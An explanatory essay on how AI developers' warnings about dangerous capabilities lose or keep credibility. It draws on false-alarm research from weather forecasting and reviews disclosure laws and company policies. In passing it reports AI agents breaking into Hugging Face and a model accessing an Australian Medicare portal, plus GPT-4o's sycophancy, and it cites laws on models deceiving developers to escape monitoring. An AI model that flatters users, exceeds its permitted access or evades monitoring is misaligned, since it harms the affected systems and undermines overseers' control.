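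The best possible advice, in the second row, was a false alarm 64 per cent of the time. People who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. When they weren't given probabilities, their decisions cost $1,084 a night, the same as those of a comparison group who had no advice. This is a small but real cry-wolf effect.

Raising the alarm very sparingly did not work either. The aid in the last row raised the fewest false alarms, and participants said they trusted it slightly more than the others, but their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of people who had never seen it would have. Stated trust in a warning is evidently a poor guide to whether people will act on it. LeClerc suspects that the freezes the aid missed put participants off.

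Telling people the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Lowering the aid's false-alarm rate from 64 to 60 per cent did not significantly change decisions, trust or compliance. When the researchers kept the rate at 64 per cent but added the probability, decisions improved by $59 a night and people followed the advice more often. Lim and colleagues list this experiment among those that found no false-alarm effect, which covers only the first of these results.

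Stating a low probability can reassure people when they should act, which is a drawback in warnings about rare dangers. In LeClerc's other road-salting experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23 per cent and salting was the better choice, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature.

### Tornadoes

The most worrying result from outside the laboratory comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In parts of the country where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher. The analysis allowed for the strength of each tornado, how common tornadoes were locally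 and how much notice people had.

Deaths are a more serious measure than opinions, but nobody had recorded whether the victims ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues therefore asked people what they had done. They telephoned households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month, and completed 804 interviews.

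Most of the areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50 per cent, yet 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, but a county ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds that a person took any protective action. People's own impression of the ratio did not significantly predict whether they acted.

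This is puzzling, because people can hardly lose patience with false alarms they have not noticed. They may copy neighbours who do not take shelter when the siren sounds, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues interviewed only 11 per cent of the households they tried, and they urge significant caution.

When asked what a false alarm was, about 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of this group thought the forecasters were lying. The same failed forecast can therefore reduce trust in its source by very different amounts, depending on whether the listener thinks it was an honest mistake.

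According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. The questions about responding involved hypothetical tornadoes, so the answers show what people intended to do rather than what they did. Still, a forecaster who withholds a warning to protect his reputation also risks losing trust if a tornado strikes.

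Lim and colleagues found no harm from false alarms. They ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter at every warning have more false alarms to remember.

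The result from Trainor and colleagues is weaker than their sample size suggests, because the survey had few participants who lived with low false-alarm rates to compare with the rest. The average false-alarm ratio in participants' counties was about 87 per cent, and for roughly three in ten participants, every local warning in five years had been false. The result still shows that a very high ratio need not destroy a warning system, and it agrees with most of the older research on hurricanes and floods that they review.

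### How a source loses its credibility

A simple calculation shows why false alarms might matter more for a new source than for a national weather service. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable, in which case 80 per cent of its warnings are true, or a promoter, in which case 20 per cent are. A promoter's warning is four times as likely to be false, so each false warning divides the odds that the source is reliable by four. After three of them:

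P(reliable) = 0.2³ / (0.2³ + 0.8³) = 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent

The listener's belief in the next warning is the average of what it would be under each of the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each possibility is. After three false warnings, that average is 0.015 × 0.8 + 0.985 × 0.2, or about 21 per cent.

| False warnings so far | Chance that the source is reliable | Belief in the next warning |
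|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 21% |

The first false warning causes most of the loss of trust. People start out with much more trust in a weather service that has made successful forecasts for decades, so it can make more mistakes before they stop listening.

Even at 21 per cent, though, the listener should often still act. If ignoring a real danger is nine times as bad as preparing needlessly, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10 per cent, and this listener's estimate never falls that low. The villagers in the fable were also wrong to stop responding, since walking up the hill was a small effort compared with losing a flock of sheep. If ignoring the danger is only three times as bad as preparing needlessly, the threshold is 25 per cent and the listener should stop responding after two false warnings.

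Together, the two calculations mean that honest warnings can look like promotion. Someone who warns of dangers that have a 10 per cent chance of being real will be right far less than 80 per cent of the time, and a listener who expects reliable sources to be right most of the time will take him for a promoter.

A source can avoid much of the loss of trust from repeated warnings by stating the probability of harm. Suppose it says each time that there is a 10 per cent chance. If that is honest, three warnings in a row will come to nothing 73 per cent of the time. If the source is exaggerating to promote its model and the true chance is 2 per cent, they will come to nothing 94 per cent of the time. A listener who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the source was honest should still see a 44 per cent chance after three warnings without harm. For the same reason, it takes a long time to expose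 a promoter who quotes low probabilities.

All of this assumes that listeners judge each source by its own record. People who think of "the AI companies" as one source will hold OpenAI's mistakes against Anthropic, and Anthropic's against OpenAI. A company then has less reason to be careful, because its competitors share the loss of trust when it exaggerates.

### From weather to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent, and within about an hour everybody knows whether there was a tornado. The same agency issues them all and always tells people to go indoors for a while. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States every year, so even people who have never seen one know what a tornado can do.

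Warnings about AI have few of these features. Developers issue only a handful a year, and the dangers vary as widely as voice cloning and engineered viruses. It may take years to learn whether a warning was right, and acting on one can require a hospital to replace its network. If people misjudge what share of the siren warnings in their own county are false alarms, they are unlikely to keep an accurate count of which claims about unreleased models proved true. Their response to a new warning will probably depend more on their general opinion of the companies than on the accuracy of past warnings.

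The research applies best to AI warnings that are also frequent and quick to check. The maintainers of curl, for example, can judge each report from Anthropic's scanner in hours or days, and they rejected more than half of the published ones. Their position is much the same as that of LeClerc's road managers.

When a catastrophe has never happened, experience leads people to underestimate its risk. LeClerc reviews evidence that people judge a rare event less likely when they have lived through many uneventful trials than when someone tells them the odds. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a person who ignores the warnings has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years unharmed and feeling vindicated. Tornado studies cannot show how people behave in that situation, because people in tornado country do experience tornadoes.

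### Why AI warnings are hard to score

A warning that leads people to prevent a problem can later look like a false alarm. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics concluded that the danger from the Y2K bug had been mostly hype, because countries such as Italy had prepared later and less thoroughly and also had little trouble. Engineers replied that those countries depended less on old software and had benefited from repairs that suppliers made for all their customers. Some of the faults that were missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

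Nobody can observe what January 2000 would have been like without the repairs, but engineers could check for the fault beforehand by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Tests of AI models with the safeguards switched off serve the same purpose. The British tests of Mythos Preview, for instance, were evidence for Anthropic's warning whether or not criminals later attacked a real network, but they could not show how much damage criminals would have done.

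A second obstacle is that many warnings include no date. Of the ten claims in the earlier table of warnings and outcomes, only three included a future date by which they could be proved wrong. A developer that gives no date cannot get credit for being right on time, and listeners set their own deadline. Someone who hears in April that the consequences "could be severe" may well decide by August that the warning was wrong.

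Many developers also warn about what a model can do, while the public waits to see whether harm follows. American forecasters issue a tornado watch when the weather could produce a tornado, and a tornado warning when somebody has seen one or radar suggests one. Lim and colleagues cite a study of southern residents who still counted watches as false alarms when no tornado came. A capability warning is closer to a watch, and people will probably judge it in the same way. If a model can write working exploits but nobody uses it in an attack, the developer will think its warning was correct and much of the public will think it was a false alarm.

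### Attention, trust and fear

Americans' concern about AI rose and then stayed level while the warnings continued. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and in the year that many AI executives and scientists signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. If every warning added to people's fear, concern should have kept rising, and if people had tired of the warnings, it might have fallen. But the survey question covers everything about AI, including jobs and privacy, so it is only a rough measure of the effect of warnings.

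Hoes and Gilardi randomly chose which participants read the alarming headlines, so their survey experiments are better evidence of cause. But they did not follow participants through years of similar headlines, as a test of the cry-wolf effect would need to.

People still pay attention after seven years of warnings. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 had more than 150 million views within two days. She thought it might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. One explanation she gives is that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, which gave readers a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The trust calculation would predict this response, because one confirmed danger makes up for one false alarm.

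A post's view count doesn't measure how many people believed it, let alone acted on it. A friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts asked her what people were supposed to do about the coming apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in the post. She argues that a warning this vague is more likely to produce anxiety than change. This is a columnist's judgement, but her friend's question is a fair sign of the problem.

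Dario Amodei denies that executives like him are to blame for the public's gloom. In an August 2026 post, which Ma (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he described "a crisis of trust" that went back decades and extended to governments and the whole technology industry. He thought being honest about risks was no worse for a company's credibility than avoiding the subject, and might be better.

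The tornado research gives him some support, since people who had little trust in forecasters also thought false alarms were more common, whatever the actual false-alarm rate. Distrust may come first and affect how people see the record. But people also judge Amodei on his own record. Ma notes that he famously predicted huge losses of white-collar jobs and more recently toned this down, describing AI as multiplying what workers produce. A listener who remembers only the first prediction may count it as a false alarm.

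### Blaming AI for ordinary faults

Repeated warnings can also make people see the danger where it doesn't exist. In November 2026, several computer failures hit the United States within a few days. Microsoft's email service went down on the 12th. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. On the 16th, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with online banking and United Airlines had a system failure.

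That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. He then passed on an unnamed technology expert's theory that the cause was "SI", or superintelligence. According to the theory, AI programs that write and correct their own code were setting off changes that older systems could not keep up with. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that Mullin said this "kind of makes sense", but he offered no technical evidence.

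News outlets stated the claim more firmly as it spread. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a second-hand theory as the Secretary's own conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) discussed the outages alongside Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, but also reported that neither officials nor the companies had found evidence of malicious AI.

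Investigators found more ordinary causes. At the FAA, they focused on a router that a contractor had installed at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The transportation secretary said the installation had overloaded a communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted 17 of the agency's 22 high-altitude traffic control centres. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft reported a shortage of network capacity.

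Two days after the interview, Mullin appeared before a House committee with the deputy director of the FBI and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. All three said the failures were unconnected and that no attack had caused them. Clayton attributed them to "maintenance and technical changes", according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

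An ordinary fault was a likelier explanation than the expert's theory from the start, because routers and software updates were causing large failures long before AI could write code. Several failures in one week did little to change that. The theory was still possible, since programmers now use AI to write a great deal of code, and some of it will contain bugs that bring systems down. Investigators had not yet established exactly why the new router caused the overload.

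Wrongly blaming AI for a failure does harm even when nobody panics. If officials blame superintelligence for a failed router, they have less reason to replace the old equipment that the router overloaded. The public also hears another false alarm about AI, although no developer raised it.

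## Who should be told, and what should the warning say?

Forlini's friend asked what people were supposed to do about the coming apocalypse. The answer depends on who they are, so a developer that wants its warning to prevent harm has to decide whom to tell first and how much to tell each audience.

### Three audiences

| Audience | What it can do | What could go wrong if it knows |
|---|---|---|
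| Governments | Test the model, demand better security, change the law, alert allies | Officials leak trade secrets, or spies want the ability for themselves |
| Defenders, such as software maintainers, hospitals and companies that make DNA to order | Repair flaws, screen orders, watch for attacks | Some are the developer's competitors, and every new user of the model is another chance of theft |
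| The public | Press for rules, check the developer's claims, take simple precautions | Attackers read whatever the public reads |

Governments have powers that no company has. If one developer reports a dangerous ability, a government can test other developers' models of similar size to see whether they have it too. It can compel the developer to protect the model against theft, and it can ask its intelligence agencies whether a hostile state is close to developing the same ability. But a government that learns of a new way to break into computers may prefer to use it rather than have the flaw fixed. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because it was useful for spying. After hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals.

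Defenders need the most detail, but each needs only the part that concerns it. The maintainers of curl have to know about flaws in curl, and a company that makes DNA has to know what to look for in its orders. A developer can divide the information so that no single leak reveals much. Access to the model itself is harder to divide, as Anthropic learned when unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it.

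Attackers can read a public warning, so it should leave out anything they could use to cause harm. It is still worth giving, because officials and companies can keep a private warning quiet or fail to act on it, and because outside experts can catch developers' mistakes. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* points out that OpenAI's own tests failed to catch an update that made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that developers should tell the public about an ability sooner after they notice it, to leave more time to prepare.

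### From finder to defender

In June 2024 a group of researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system for private warnings, called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. They based it loosely on the way security researchers report software flaws. It has four steps:

1. A finder notices that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder is usually the developer, but it could be an outside tester, a government institute or an employee.
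2. The finder reports the ability to a coordinator, ideally an office of the US government. The report includes the test results, the safeguards the developer plans and the computing power it used. It leaves out the model's design and training methods, which rivals and spies would want.
3. The coordinator decides how urgent the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger. For hacking this would be CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and for biological weapons the Department of Health and Human Services.
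4. That agency leads a working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts, which checks the finding and organises the response.

In the researchers' imaginary example of the system at work, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the tests, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to look for flaws across several kinds of infrastructure, and the operators fix them. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

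Project Glasswing followed much the same plan, with Anthropic as coordinator, but its backlog of unpatched flaws suggests that expecting a good outcome is optimistic. The researchers estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, but most of the expense would fall on whoever makes the repairs.

The system is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the ability. That works only while attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The proposal also sets no deadline for making a report public, and without one like Project Zero's, government agencies could be as slow as software vendors once were. No existing agency is responsible for some dangers. A model that deceives its developer is not obviously a matter for health or energy officials, so the coordinator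 might have to deal with it alone.

Only parts of the system exist today. The researchers had expected to build on a 2023 executive order that made developers report test results to the Department of Commerce, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. There are plenty of finders, including the companies' own testers, METR and the British and American government institutes. Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme have organised some of the defenders. The coordinator is the weakest part. Two American states have assigned offices to receive reports, but mostly about incidents that have already happened. A developer with a newly dangerous model still largely decides for itself which officials and defenders to warn.

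### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the law's test for "systemic risk", or once the developer knows that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the Commission can hear of a model well before its release. But the notice is mainly about the scale of training, and a developer can send it without having tested the model for dangerous abilities.

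Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise more. The code requires them to report on each model, including how they have used it internally, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

US states have gone further than the federal government. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in September 2025, a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). This duty applies to frontier developers regardless of revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove details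 to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what they removed and justify it as far as they safely can.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. That version is closer to California's law than the original was, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's law does.

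| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that meets the test for systemic risk | European Commission | Two weeks |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | A new frontier model | The public | On or before deployment |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
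| SB 53 | Risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act | Risks from internal use | New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

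The public will see little of what developers report to state governments. New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state will publish only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2028. California's yearly summaries are due to begin by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

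None of these rules requires a developer to warn the public before release that a model is dangerous. SB 53 comes closest, but a company can comply by publishing its report on release, which leaves no time to prepare. The report may be due earlier if the company begins with restricted access, because California counts giving a model to third parties as deployment unless they receive it mainly to help develop or evaluate it. A programme like Glasswing might therefore trigger the duty months before the public can use the model. But SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to tell the public about Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before the rollout began.

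### Telling Australia

OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A legal deadline might have shortened the delay, depending on its wording.

Suppose a company learns on the 1st of a month that its model has entered a foreign government's system. A 24-hour rule would require a report by the 2nd, New York's ordinary rule by the 4th and California's by the 16th. If the agency that runs the system hears early, it can save its activity logs before the system overwrites them, change passwords and check whether anyone else has used the same route.

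The American deadlines might still not have helped Australia. Developers report to state offices, and New York's law authorises its office to pass the reports on but leaves much to its discretion. The deadlines also apply only to incidents that count as critical. California's definition covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms. Like New York's, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could enter a health portal without causing any of these harms or deceiving its developer in this way.

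A rule that protected Australia would have to name the owner of the affected system as a recipient and count the deadline from when the developer discovers the access. Companies may object that they seldom know within three days what has happened. But New York lets a developer amend its report later, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so the first report can be short and uncertain.

### What companies promise

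The companies' own safety policies fill some of these gaps, but often in cautious language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent.

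Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August its policy said only that it "may notify" them. Anthropic made one of the firmer promises, to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, but it has since rewritten its policy.

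Companies have some reason to say only that they "may notify" the police, since they cannot foresee every case and a rigid promise might force them to reveal something useful to attackers. But if a company then tells the police nothing, nobody can show that it broke its word.

A company can also do more than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment by OpenAI to alert anyone when a model reached the Critical level, yet OpenAI told the public about Astra. They acknowledge that published policies may not reflect what companies do in practice. They also found that no company promised to let external testers write their reports independently and without suppression, which is their most troubling finding for anyone who relies on outside checks.

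### Models that stay inside the company

Release dates and transparency reports don't help much with a model that a developer uses only for its own work. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on the models they use internally for sensitive tasks, such as AI research, writing training data and maintaining their own systems. The reports would cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who makes the rules.

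Companies would not welcome a long questionnaire, so the researchers picked out four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least trouble:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

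An honest answer to the question about abilities would often be a capability warning. It would also help outsiders judge what employees told Axios in November about their companies' unreleased models.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted testers would get the details. For example, a company might tell the public that a model writes some of its training data, and tell a regulator exactly which systems the model can alter.

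The researchers concede that disclosure has drawbacks. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may hurry to do the same. Staff may also look less hard for problems if they know the company will have to publish what they find. And outsiders can hardly verify a report about a model they cannot use. The researchers think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This is optimistic, since no one can punish a false statement until it is discovered.

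Their examples of outside testing are more reassuring. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR later published an assessment of the risks from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all given it access to their most capable internal models.

### What a useful warning contains

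The best warnings so far have given readers something to check and something to do. A complete one would contain seven things:

- It names the ability. "The model can write working attacks on web browsers" tells a defender far more than "advanced cyber capabilities".
- It gives the test evidence, including how many attempts the model made, whether its safeguards were on, and how well an older model or a person did on the same test.
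- It states a probability and a date, since road managers in LeClerc's experiments made better decisions when they saw the odds.
- It says who should act and what they should do first.
- It says what the developer is withholding and why, with a published hash if the developer wants to prove later what it knew.
- It names an outside tester, and says who chose the tests and whether the tester may publish the results freely.
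- It promises to report the outcome on a particular day, whether or not the warning proves right.

Anthropic did well by this standard when it announced Mythos Preview. It described the ability, compared the model with its predecessor, gave defenders a programme to join, published hashes and promised to report back. Its main omission was a dated forecast, which it later supplied without a probability. OpenAI's first notice about Astra gave outsiders much less to check. A developer that is still testing may have little evidence to offer, but it can at least say when the tests will finish.

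### Rewriting a vague warning

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that frontier models were "on the cusp" of helping people without expertise to make biological weapons, according to Transformer. The phrase specifies an ability but no date or probability, so nobody could have judged a year later whether the warning had been right. A better version might read as follows (all figures and dates are invented).

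> The company estimates a 40 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2027, one of its models with safeguards switched off will help novices succeed at a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices who use only the internet. It bases this estimate on written tests, on which its latest model scored 70 per cent and the previous one 45 per cent. An independent institute will run a trial with 1,000 people and is free to publish the results. Health agencies should review their stocks of protective equipment now, and companies that make DNA should check that they screen every order. The company is not publishing the test questions because they could help an attacker, but it has given them to the government. By 31 March 2028, it will report the outcome or explain why the trial has not taken place.

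The trial has to be large because few novices succeed. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, about one in 20 people completed the core tasks. At that rate, about 25 of 500 people without AI would succeed, compared with about 50 of 500 people using a model that doubled the rate. With that trial's 153 participants split between the two groups, the same doubling would mean about four successes without AI and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

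The forecast is about what novices can do in a laboratory, so it can be right even if nobody ever carries out an attack. If health agencies prepare well, the company will not look foolish the way the engineers who warned of the Y2K bug did after the repairs succeeded.

Anyone could grade the forecast with the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 40 per cent scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the model doubles the success rate, and 0.4² = 0.16 if it does not.

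This method gives a company a reason not to exaggerate. Suppose that it really believes the chance is 40 per cent but says 80 per cent to impress investors. The score it should expect is then

0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40,

while the honest figure would give

0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

A developer that understates the danger should also expect a worse score. A single result proves little, since a company that forecasts 80 per cent will sometimes be lucky. Developers issue so few warnings that an average score could take years to become informative, though it could take less time if several companies forecast the same trials.

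### Attackers and lawyers

Developers have two reasons to avoid such precision. It could help attackers, and it could help people who want to sue.

Criminals can learn from a precise warning which model is worth stealing and roughly how long defenders have left. Any public warning carries some of this risk, but an attacker learns little from a probability, the name of a testing institute or advice to screen orders. Methods and unrepaired flaws are much more dangerous to publish, and a developer can share them only with defenders. If just naming the ability would help attackers, the developer should warn defenders privately and set a date for telling the public. A vague public warning would be worse, because it would alert attackers without giving defenders anything to act on.

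Lawyers will worry more about any probability stated in the warning. If a company puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 40 per cent and releases the model anyway, the victims of an attack can quote the figure to show that the company knew of the danger. If nothing happens, shareholders may complain that the company misled them.

A vague warning protects a company from victims' lawsuits less than it seems to, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents, which may well contain the estimate the warning left out. A company that published the estimate can at least show that it told people in time to prepare.

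An honest forecast of 40 per cent does not become false if the event fails to occur. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. American securities law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, but not those a company makes in connection with its IPO. A company that has published its evidence and doubts should find these defences easier to use than one that wrote "on the cusp".

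The 2024 proposal would protect companies from liability for what they reported to the coordinator and keep trade secrets out of reach of freedom of information requests. This would make companies franker with officials. If the liability protection were too broad, though, a company could report a danger privately and then carry on as before. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only the report. Nobody could then sue a company for giving a warning, but people harmed by the model could still sue if the company released it without adequate safeguards.
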